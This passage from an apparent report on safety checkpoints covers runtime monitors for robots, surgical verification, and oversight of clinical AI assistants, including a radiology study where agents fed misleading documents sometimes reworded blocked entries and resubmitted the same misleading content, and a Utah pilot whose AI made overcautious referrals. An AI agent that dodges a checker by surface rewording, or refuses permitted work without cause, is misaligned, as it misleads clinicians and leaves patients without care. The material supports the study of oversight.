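| Frequent exposure, hardly avoidable | c | e |

The level sets how reliable the protective function must be. At level a, dangerous failures must occur less than once in 10,000 hours, and at level e, less than once in 10 million hours. Suppose a worker enters a robot's cage once a shift to clear a jam, and the arm could crush him before he could step back. The function that keeps the arm still then needs level d. If the arm can only move slowly while the door is open, he can get out of its way, and level c is enough.

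ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, uses finer scales. Severity runs from S1 to S3, exposure to the driving situation from E1 to E4, and controllability, the ability of drivers and others to avoid the harm, from C1 (easy) to C3 (difficult or impossible). Adding the three numbers gives the same grade as the standard's table. A total of 10 gives D, the strictest grade, while 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management.

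In both schemes, exposure is how often people are in a situation where a failure could hurt them, not how often the machine fails. Designers can therefore grade a hazard before they know any error rates, just as they can rank actions by severity.

In a rough application of the scales to the two accidents, the grade depends on human supervision. A failure to brake for a pedestrian in a city is S3 and E4. If at least 90 per cent of drivers could step in and prevent the harm, controllability is C2 and the grade is C; otherwise controllability is C3 and the grade is D. A company that counts on an attentive operator can therefore justify a less reliable braking system, but Uber's operator was not attentive, and a driverless taxi has no operator at the wheel.

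Moving off with a person under the car is rated S3 and C3, but few vehicles are ever in that situation, so exposure is E1. The total is 7, which gives only grade A. That grade may be defensible for the standard's purpose, which is to decide how much effort to put into making a function reliable, but it is a poor guide to whether the car should wait for a check. The checking rule applies to each occasion separately, so a check for a very rare situation adds little burden overall but is no less valuable when the situation occurs.

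ISO 26262 also deals with malfunctions, but Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the Cruise taxi. The design itself could not handle the situation. Koopman points to a separate standard, ISO 21448, for such shortcomings.

### Controllers that can override

Where a person would be too slow, engineers can give a simple automatic controller the power to overrule a complex one. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes this arrangement, called the Simplex architecture. The complex controller normally runs the machine. The simple one performs less well, but engineers can analyse it thoroughly and work out in advance the states from which it can keep the machine safe. At every cycle, a monitor checks whether the complex controller's next command could take the machine outside those states. If it could, the simple controller takes over.

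The monitor does not have to judge whether the complex controller's plan is a good one. For a mobile robot approaching a person, it can compare the remaining distance with the distance needed to stop,

d = v × t + v² ÷ (2a),

where v is the robot's speed, t the time the check and the brakes take to respond, and a the deceleration. At 2 metres per second, with braking at 2 metres per second squared and a response time of 0.1 seconds, the robot needs 1.2 metres. A human supervisor who takes 1.5 seconds to react would need 4 metres. A remote operator who takes five seconds to connect would need 11, which is longer than many rooms.

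The formula also gives designers a reason not to make the monitor too cautious. If they assume the worst about the floor, the brakes and the person's next step, the robot will stop whenever anybody walks past, and its owner may be tempted to switch the monitor off.

Volvo's emergency braking could have served as the simple controller in Tempe. Once Uber had changed its radars' frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking command takes priority, the two systems could run together. A monitor that depends on the complex system's perception would have been much weaker. If that perception wrongly shows a clear lane, neither the monitor nor the complex system will brake, which is a common-cause failure.

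Research groups have tested similar monitors on robots. In one case study that Farrell and colleagues describe, a monitor checked the distance between a gantry robot and a human worker in a simulated warehouse. In another, researchers deliberately introduced faults into a robotic arm designed to capture space debris, and the monitors detected them. The limits of the physical hardware affected some of the arm's requirements that had appeared to hold in simulation, so a monitor that has passed only simulated tests still needs testing on the real machine.

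A monitor can also check conditions before a single action. In a third case study, a robot hands a table leg to a person and lets go only if the person's gaze, hand position and grip pressure are all right. The release can't be undone, and the three readings take only a moment.

### Choosing the moments to check

A distance rule works when the danger is easy to measure. For more varied tasks, researchers have tried to calculate which moments matter. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, defined a critical state as one where it matters greatly which action the robot chooses. Let Q(s, a) be the robot's estimate of how well things will go if it takes action a in state s. The state is critical if

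highest Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > threshold.

On an empty road, a car's options of steering slightly left, steering slightly right or going straight might have values of 9, 9 and 10. The best is only 0.7 above the average, so the choice hardly matters. If steering left would hit a cyclist and has a value of −1,000, the gap rises to about 337. Huang and colleagues found in user studies that showing people a robot's critical states, where this gap is large, helped them decide whether to use the robot and when to take control.

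The gap in value between actions is zero when every action leads to disaster, as was nearly the case in Tempe 0.2 seconds before impact. A check at that point is useless, so a low score would be correct. A more serious problem is that the robot itself estimates the values. Uber's system treated the pedestrian as stationary or moving along another lane for several seconds, so it would have assigned similar values to braking and driving on. Designers can therefore use critical states, like a system's own uncertainty, to add checks but not to remove them.

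Checking at regular intervals avoids that dependence. *Agentic Robot* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a simulated arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A planner splits a task into steps, such as picking up the soup and putting it in the basket. The arm receives ten commands a second, and every 20 commands a small vision-language model looks at recent images and judges whether the current step is complete. If it isn't, the model judges whether the arm is stuck. If the arm is stuck, it lifts its gripper and tries again.

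Yang and colleagues compared checks every 10, 20 and 50 steps. On three sets of shorter tasks, the interval made little difference. On the long tasks, the success rate fell from 61.8 per cent with checks every 20 steps to 55.8 per cent with checks every 50. Checking every 10 steps brought no further benefit and took more time.

The quality of the check mattered more than its timing. With a verifier not trained for the job, success on the long tasks dropped to 35.3 per cent, below the 53.7 per cent that the underlying model achieved with no planner or verifier. The untrained verifier failed to recognize finished steps, so the arm kept repeating them, and these false stops did more damage than the errors the check was supposed to catch.

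A verifier can also judge one step correctly but miss a problem that the step creates for the next. When the arm had to put two moka pots on a stove, it often placed the first in the middle, which completed that step but left no room for the second. The system did slightly worse on this task than the model without checks (17 per cent against 22). The verifier would have had to check whether the first pot's position allowed the task to continue.

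All of these checks come after the arm has moved. That is acceptable when the arm is handling soup in a simulator and can try again, but a verifier that checks every two seconds could not stop it from knocking a pan of hot oil off a stove. *RoboMonkey* (Kwok and colleagues, 2025) generates several candidate movements, and a separate model picks the best one before the robot moves. This is closer to verification before execution, but a model that only ranks candidates will still choose one when all of them are dangerous. For serious hazards, it would also need to be able to reject every candidate and have a safe way to wait.

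### Before the surgeon cuts

In gallbladder surgery, cutting is a physical action that can wait for verification. To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon has to close and cut the cystic duct, which connects it to the main bile duct, and the cystic artery, which supplies it with blood. The worst common mistake is to cut the main bile duct instead. Surgeons can repair it, but the repair is a major operation, and some patients have lasting problems. Cutting is the critical step because a clip on the wrong duct does less harm if somebody notices soon, when the surgeon can usually take it off.

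In 1995, the surgeon Steven Strasberg and two colleagues described a condition to meet before clipping or cutting anything, the critical view of safety. It has three parts:

- The surgeon has cleared the fat and fibrous tissue from the triangle between the gallbladder, the liver and the bile duct.
- The surgeon has separated the lowest part of the gallbladder from the liver.
- Two structures, and only two, can be seen entering the gallbladder.

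To meet the condition, a surgeon needs positive evidence that the structures are the right ones, so seeing nothing wrong is not enough. The condition also tests the preparatory work, as a good check on a critical step should. If the team can't obtain the view, the surgeon can remove only part of the gallbladder or ask a colleague for help, so refusing to cut rarely leaves the patient without options.

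In 2025, SRT-H, a surgical robot from a group led by Johns Hopkins University, performed the clipping and cutting stage of gallbladder removal on organs from dead pigs. A high-level model gives instructions in ordinary language, including corrections when something goes wrong, and a low-level model turns them into movements. The procedure has 17 tasks, from grasping the gallbladder to clipping and cutting, and the robot completed them on all eight test organs without human intervention.

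This is an impressive demonstration of skill but weak evidence of safety. With eight successes and no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 31 per cent. Most estimates for human surgeons are a few bile duct injuries per 1,000 operations, so showing that a robot does as well would take at least 1,000 operations without such an injury. The organs also did not bleed or move with a patient's breathing. The duct and artery were already exposed when the robot started, so the experiment did not test whether it could establish the critical view.

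For a robot like this, the main check should come before the first clip. A shorter check before each cut should confirm that the clips are secure and the scissors are on the right structure. There are only two cuts, and an anaesthetized patient can normally wait a minute or two for each. During each check, the robot should hold its instruments still and clear of the tissue, and the surgeon needs a way to take over at once if bleeding starts.

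The supervising surgeon is the obvious person to perform the check, but may need more than the robot's video. Way and colleagues (2003) analysed 252 bile duct injuries and attributed 97 per cent of them to a visual illusion in which the surgeon mistook the wrong duct for the right one. A supervisor looking at the same picture could easily make the same mistake, especially if the robot has already marked where it plans to cut. The surgeon should therefore judge the three conditions before seeing the robot's plan. When the anatomy is unclear, the team can inject dye into the ducts and take an X-ray, which provides information that the camera cannot.

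Software could help, but it is not ready to approve a cut alone. Mascagni and colleagues (2022) trained a model to assess the critical view from video images, with a balanced accuracy of about 71 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A model this accurate could be used to prompt the surgeon to look again, as long as the surgeon must still approve the cut.

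## Clinical assistants

Clinical assistants are language-model systems that help with medical work. They act mostly through text, so an error can look exactly like a correct entry, whereas a surgeon supervising a robot can see the tissue it is about to cut. Their tasks range from finding a test result to prescribing a drug, and a designer can sort these tasks by the consequences of an error.

| Task | Worst credible result of an error | Last point at which somebody can prevent the harm |
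|---|---|---|
| Retrieve a document | A clinician relies on another patient's result | Before anybody acts on it |
| Summarize a record | A clinician never learns of an allergy | Before a decision that depends on the summary |
| Advise a clinician | A patient gets the wrong treatment or misses an urgent test | Before the treatment, or while the missed test would still help |
| Write to the record | A surgical team operates on the wrong side | Before somebody acts on the entry |
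| Order a test or procedure | A needless biopsy causes serious bleeding | Before the procedure starts |
| Prescribe a drug | A fatal interaction with another drug | Before the patient takes it |

A person decides what happens after an assistant retrieves, summarizes or advises, but an assistant that writes, orders or prescribes changes something that other people then act on, often without checking the source.

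An assistant's job description can be misleading about where it belongs in this table. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, propose grading agents in drug development by their autonomy, the reversibility of their actions, their transparency and their effect on patients. They base the grade on what an agent could do with its tools and passwords if its controls failed, as well as what its designers intend. By that standard, a summarizing assistant with permission to edit the record should be graded as one that writes to it.

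### How medicine already chooses what to check

Hospitals had to ration checks long before they had AI. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices publishes lists of high-alert medications, which are drugs with a heightened risk of causing significant harm when used wrongly. Errors with these drugs need not be more common than errors with others, so the institute in effect ranks drugs by severity first. Its list for hospitals includes insulin, opioids, blood thinners, chemotherapy and concentrated potassium chloride, and is compiled from error reports, published studies and practitioners' opinions.

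The institute advises hospitals to keep manual double checks for the tasks where an error would do the most harm. It does not recommend them for every drug on the list, since they may be impractical for some.

Requiring verification for every order of a particular drug can also be too broad. Patients with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and some have died after taking it daily by mistake, but certain cancer treatments do require daily doses. The institute therefore recommends that ordering software default to a weekly dose and block a daily order until the prescriber confirms that the patient has cancer. Weekly orders don't need this confirmation.

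Many hospitals grade errors after the event using an index from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), an American body, with categories from A to I. Category A covers circumstances that could lead to an error, and B covers errors that never reached the patient. In C, the error reached the patient without causing harm, and in D, the patient needed monitoring or treatment to ensure there was no harm. E covers temporary harm, and F covers temporary harm that led to or prolonged a hospital stay. G covers permanent harm, H covers errors that made life-saving treatment necessary, and I covers death.

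The index classifies errors by their outcome, which depends partly on luck. A tenfold overdose of insulin is category B if a nurse notices it in time and category I if it kills the patient. This makes the index more useful for estimating the average severity of a class of errors than for judging a single error, although the average may be too high if staff report harmful errors more readily than harmless ones.

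### The American test for software that advises clinicians

Since 2016, US law has exempted software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as patient records and guidelines, and it must support health professionals in preventing, diagnosing or treating disease. It must also let those professionals independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

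The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the conditions in guidance last revised in January 2026. For the fourth, it recommends that developers describe in plain language who the software is for, what information it needs, how it reaches a recommendation and how they tested it. The software should also show the patient's relevant details and point out any that are missing. Software for urgent decisions generally fails this condition because the clinician has no time to review the basis for its recommendation. The 2026 revision relaxed the rules for software that offers a single recommendation. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements.

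This test covers only whether a clinician can review a recommendation, not whether the clinician does so or how many errors the review catches. "Independently" here means using one's own judgement, which a clinician can do even when the software has selected all the information. Software could therefore pass even if its user is a weak check in practice. The test still has some value, because a clinician who can see that a dose depends on a particular kidney result can notice that the result is two years old. With a language model, links to the original results are more useful than the model's explanation, which may be plausible without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

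### Advice with something missing

A clinician who reviews the basis of a software's recommendations is poorly placed to notice one that it should have made but didn't. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured how often such omissions could cause harm, and have since updated the results with models they tested in May and June 2026. Their benchmark, NOHARM, has 100 cases based on real requests from physicians to specialists at Stanford. A panel of 29 physicians rated the harm that could come from taking or omitting each of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians who rated the action agreed that it was.

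The main comparison covered 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering. Depending on the system, 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases contained a potentially severe error. Omissions accounted for more than 80 per cent of these errors. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37 per cent of cases, more than following any of the systems, so blocking an assistant's advice is not automatically safe.

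The omission figure may be too high, because the automatic grader was strict and often scored an action as missing if a model implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. The cases were written consultations about outpatients, and the study measured potential harm, not injuries. Even if the true share of omissions is well below 80 per cent, a reviewer who can only approve or reject the proposed actions will miss much of the potential harm.

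Wu and colleagues also had 101 physicians write plans for six cases each, with and without AI. Help from GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but they still scored below the leading models working alone, and they often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. Plans that included all of its suggestions would have scored higher than either the physicians or the model. The physicians and the model made different errors, which is useful in a check, but the physicians left much of that advantage unused.

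One remedy is for the reviewer to write down the tests and treatments they expect before reading the assistant's plan, then compare the two. A second system can do the same. In the NOHARM tests, teams of models from different companies did better than models reviewing their own work, though a weak model as final reviewer could make the result worse.

### Alerts graded by severity in Nairobi

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, most patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then work under supervision for a year. A tool called AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o, checks the officers' work by reading the record as they fill it in. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes how the tool grades its findings. Green means no concern. Yellow means a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. Red means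 a safety-critical problem, and the officer has to read and acknowledge the alert before continuing.

Penda had to adjust both the threshold for red alerts and the timing of the check. In early tests, gaps in the patient's history triggered too many red alerts, so the developers relaxed that criterion but kept red alerts for missing vital signs. They also tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. The final version runs whenever the officer moves on from an important field, such as the diagnosis, while the decision is still easy to change.

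The first large study compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Korom and colleagues, some of whom work for Penda or OpenAI, report that officers with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. The share of these officers' visits that started with a red alert fell from 45 to 35 per cent during the study, which suggests that they learned to avoid the problems that triggered the alerts.

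Better decisions did not measurably improve patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,347 of their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2 per cent of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0 per cent of those whose officers did not. But after adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favour (95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). This interval is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures, so a large benefit is unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

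A panel of physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92 per cent of cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4 per cent. Officers followed the advice fully in 20 per cent of cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. The panel considered the officer's response justified in 28 per cent of cases. Requiring officers to acknowledge an alert did not ensure that they dealt with it properly.

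Officers also make the opposite mistake of accepting potentially harmful advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 visits with an earlier version, which officers had to start themselves, and found potentially harmful advice in 115. In 67 of those, the officer adopted at least part of the advice in the final notes. Follow-up found no resulting injuries. These figures are not directly comparable with those for the later version, where officers often failed to act fully on good advice, because the versions and methods differed. But neither set of figures supports treating a clinician's presence as a reliable check.

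AI Consult also works only from the officer's own record, so it can detect a missing temperature but has no other reading to check a wrong one against.

### Advice held until a physician approves

One version of AMIE, Google's conversational system for interviewing patients by text, has a stricter checkpoint. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), this guardrailed AMIE took a patient's history but withheld any individualized diagnosis or recommendation. A separate model screened each reply for such advice and could have the reply rewritten up to three times. The system then drafted a medical note and a message to the patient. A physician could read the conversation, edit the drafts, and either approve the message or arrange a follow-up consultation.

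Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement on 60 scenarios with actors as patients. AMIE gave no individual advice in 90 per cent of them. The figure was 91.7 per cent for nurse practitioners and physician assistants working under the same restriction, and 71.7 per cent for early-career physicians. In the rest of AMIE's conversations, the actor received some advice before a physician had seen it. A language model's judgement is therefore a weaker safeguard than software that cannot send a message without approval. AMIE's formal message had to wait for approval, but its conversation could not be held in the same way.

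The supervising physicians approved AMIE's message, sometimes after editing it, in 93.3 per cent of scenarios. Their edits improved the diagnosis in four of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. Independent physicians rated the supervisors' decisions favourably in half of AMIE's cases. Supervising took about 40 per cent less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study, but the review may have added little safety.

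The reviewers probably had difficulty partly because of the material they were given. AMIE covered 64 per cent of the warning signs that examiners considered important, more than either group of clinicians, but a reviewer reading the transcript could not know how the patient would have answered the questions AMIE had not asked. Reviewers also saw AMIE's proposed diagnosis alongside the evidence, which may have primed them.

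Live supervision avoids the wait but needs a physician for the whole conversation. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), AMIE discussed possible diagnoses directly with 100 patients before their appointments at a clinic in Boston. A physician watched each conversation by video and could stop it for reasons such as a risk of harm or severe distress, but none had to be stopped. By the rule of three, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be about 3 per cent. It could be higher among patients in general, because the study excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints. After each conversation, the supervisor spoke to the patient and corrected any errors before the patient acted on what AMIE had told them.

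### Writing to the radiology record

When an assistant writes to a record, there may be no conversation in which someone could correct its mistakes. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), six AI agents did paperwork in a simulated radiology department. They prepared the radiology part of a tumour board (a meeting at which specialists plan cancer treatment), updated the status of recommended follow-up scans and recorded whether somebody had communicated a finding.

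The study used 48 basic scenarios. For 43 of them, the researchers added a version in which one outside document contained a plausible but misleading statement, such as a transfer letter that put a collapsed lung on the wrong side. Each agent worked through all 91 versions under three sets of safeguards, for a total of 1,638 episodes across all agents. Before the main runs, three radiologists agreed on the severity of the typical error in every scenario, rating it high if the error could immediately affect the patient's care. A program then compared the agents' statements with a reference that neither the agents nor the checker could see.

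The lightest safeguards were ordinary permissions, which limited what each agent could do. The next level added 11 fixed rules, such as requiring that a cited report exist and be current. The third added a language model, Gemma-4-31B, which read every proposed entry with the sources and checked for unsupported certainty, contradictions and important omissions. When a safeguard blocked an action, it returned the reason, and the agent could revise the action twice.

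| Safeguards | Episodes with a high-severity error | Change from permissions only (95% confidence interval) | Share of blocks that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% | – | – |
| Permissions and rules | 16.7% | −2.8 points (−6.1 to 0.5) | 36% |
| Permissions, rules and language-model checker | 13.2% | −6.2 points (−9.5 to −3.0) | 32% |

Together, the rules and the checker removed about a third of the high-severity errors. With every safeguard in place, 17.4 per cent of episodes with misleading documents still had a high-severity error, compared with 25.0 per cent with permissions only.

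In one scenario, a scan revealed an unexpected blood clot in the lungs, with no record that anybody had told the treating team. An X-ray report from the day before noted that the radiologist had reported a different finding, fluid around the lung, by phone. The agent GLM-5.3 correctly recorded the clot as not communicated, but also listed the fluid as communicated in the summary of the new scan. A hurried reader might have concluded that the team already knew the new scan's results. A rule blocked the entry because it cited a report from another examination. The agent then removed the statement about the fluid and asked for somebody to tell the team about the clot in person.

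This rule worked because the error broke a formal link between a statement and its source, but a letter that names the wrong side can satisfy every rule of this kind. Most agents had read the misleading document and treated it as accurate, since they opened it in 83 per cent of the relevant episodes, whether or not they went on to make a serious error, and 58 per cent of the erroneous statements cited it.

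The checker read the same documents as the agents, so it had no separate evidence for correcting them. Eminovic and colleagues replaced it with a larger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, for two of the agents, and errors did not fall further. That comparison was a single run, but it is consistent with the cases themselves being the shared cause of error. With permissions only, 21 of the 48 scenarios produced no high-severity error from any agent, while three produced one from all six. Checking such cases requires evidence from outside the documents. A radiologist could look at the image to see which lung has collapsed, or phone the ward to ask whether the team knows about the clot.

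The study also recorded when errors took effect. Of 502 high-severity violations, 45 per cent occurred when the agent wrote its document, 55 per cent when it reported the task complete and none when it retrieved information. The zero is largely due to the scoring, which counted only statements or claims the agent had made. The agent may still have made mistakes in reading, but these did no harm here until it wrote something down. This supports checking writing and completion and leaving reading unchecked, apart from access controls that protect privacy.

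The errors at completion are perhaps the more useful finding for designers, who could easily treat "task finished" as a harmless status message. In a hospital, other people take a closed task as a sign that they can stop worrying about it. If an agent closes a follow-up that never took place, a growing nodule may go unexamined. Eminovic and colleagues counted a missing step as an unsupported claim of completion if it could have immediate consequences, so a check at completion can also catch omissions. A good check would require evidence of each required step. The researchers suggest that a person confirm before a task is closed, and that safeguards flag any statement that conflicts with another source.

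With all safeguards active, there were 595 blocks in 546 episodes, and 404 of them were unnecessary. The unnecessary blocks did little damage in the simulation because the agent could try again, and the share of tasks completed correctly did not fall detectably. But sending every block to a person would have taken a lot of reviewers' time. A high-severity error remained in 41 of the 170 episodes with at least one justified block, in some cases because the agent removed the phrase that had triggered the block and resubmitted the misleading content.

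Every scenario was synthetic, in German and limited to text, so the percentages do not estimate error rates in real departments. No radiologist independently checked the program's scoring of the agents. The combined results for the six agents come from an exploratory analysis, and the effect of the safeguards was not clear for any single agent. A Claude model helped draft the scenarios, which could have favoured Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent with the fewest high-severity errors. With permissions only, it made such errors in 7.3 per cent of episodes, compared with 27.1 per cent for GLM-5.3. The study is better evidence about where to place checks than about how many errors they would stop in practice.

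### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah has gone furthest towards letting an AI prescribe. Under an agreement with the state, a system from the start-up Doctronic asks patients about their health, reviews their prescription history and decides whether to renew a drug they already take. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived the legal requirements that would have prevented this, and that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

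Utah limited the pilot mainly according to the potential consequences of the system's actions. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* adds that the pilot excludes pain drugs, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and injectable drugs.

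These exclusions remove opioids and injected insulin, two familiar groups of high-alert drugs, but not necessarily all the others. Some diabetes tablets are also on the high-alert lists because they can cause dangerously low blood sugar.

Physician review is due to loosen in stages. In phase one, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). In phase two, the physician reviews the prescription soon after it is issued. Accounts differ on when the stages change. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefit manager, says phase one covers the first 250 patients and phase two the next 1,000. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by random sampling of about 10 per cent.

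The evidence is stronger if physicians review 250 renewals in each drug class rather than 250 in total. If they found no serious error in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent. Reviewing 250 in each class would set that limit separately for classes such as blood pressure drugs and antidepressants. With 250 patients spread over 192 drugs, some drugs might hardly appear at all. Reviewing a 10 per cent sample afterwards can reveal a rising error rate, but it leaves nine in ten wrong renewals unexamined.

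In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months. TechTarget reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and that the reviewing physician agreed in 91 per cent of those. In the other 9 per cent, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI referred the remaining 28 per cent of cases to a physician, who considered 31 per cent of these referrals overcautious. At these rates, 1,000 requests would include about 65 recommended renewals that a physician would have held back and about 87 overcautious referrals.

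The 91 per cent is weak evidence of safety. The physicians judged each renewal on information the AI had gathered, so they could not catch a symptom it had failed to ask about. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, they were also Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small. The results do not show how many of the disputed renewals would have harmed anyone. Doctronic had earlier told regulators that its AI matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent care cases, but that figure came from the company's own review of a different task.

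Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot in April 2026, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only after the launch. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that the board still wanted it stopped. The state has not suspended it. In a *Policy Memorandum* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), officials examined whether the AI should be required to have access to the patient's record from an in-person clinic, which would give it information that patients may forget or leave out. Headlines have described prescriptions without a doctor, which the agreement permits, but in the latest published accounts the pilot is still in phase one and a physician approves every renewal. The state has also started an independent review of the results.

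### Whether a physician should have to sign

Physicians' groups argue that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because the patient's condition may have changed since the last renewal. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News for *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that patients who come for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician has to judge whether the drug caused it. Requiring a signature also makes a named person accountable. That person can refuse, and may know things about the patient that are not available to the software.

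Supporters of automatic renewal point out that waiting can also be harmful. Medical Economics (2026) cites the Utah Department of Commerce as saying that renewals make up about 80 per cent of medication activity and that delays are a major cause of missed doses. Under the checking rule, a late approval is a false stop for every patient whose tablets run out while they wait. The NOHARM result for doing nothing supports the same point about advice.

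The other complaint is that signing becomes a formality, and considerable evidence supports it. Nurses' double checks were nearly always primed, officers in Nairobi adopted more than half of the potentially harmful advice they received, and physicians who edited AMIE's diagnoses made them worse more often than better. None of these studies tested a physician approving prescription renewals, but they suggest that a signature should not count as a safeguard until someone has measured what errors the physician's review catches.

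Delay and error are hard to balance because both can do the most harm with the same drugs. A missed blood pressure tablet, or a slightly late check on one, usually does little harm. A patient who suddenly stops an epilepsy drug may have a seizure, but renewing the drug at the wrong dose, or alongside a new drug that interacts with it, can also be dangerous. Dividing drugs into "sign" and "don't sign" works badly in such cases.

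A short supply would often be better than renewing the full prescription without review or making the patient wait. If a patient is about to run out and no physician is available, the system could renew the existing dose for a few days and hold the rest for review, provided that a fixed rule finds no known interaction or overdue blood test. This limits the harm from a wrong renewal and removes most of the harm from waiting. It suits drugs that cause harm slowly. If a single dose could cause serious harm because something has changed, the patient needs to reach a clinician the same day.

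For low-risk drugs at an unchanged dose, reviewing a renewal afterwards is reasonable if the review happens before a mistake can do lasting damage and somebody can contact the patient. Pharmacists provide another check before dispensing the drug. In Utah, they can see which renewals came from the AI and refer any of them to a physician. Their own records may also show a drug from another prescriber. New prescriptions, dose changes and high-alert drugs should still need a clinician's approval first.

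Utah could measure how well physician review catches errors while physicians still review every request. The state could add test requests with known problems to the queue, such as one where a recent kidney result makes the current dose unsafe. If physicians approved many of these, their 91 per cent agreement with the AI would be weak grounds for moving to phase two or for thinking that staying in phase one protects patients.
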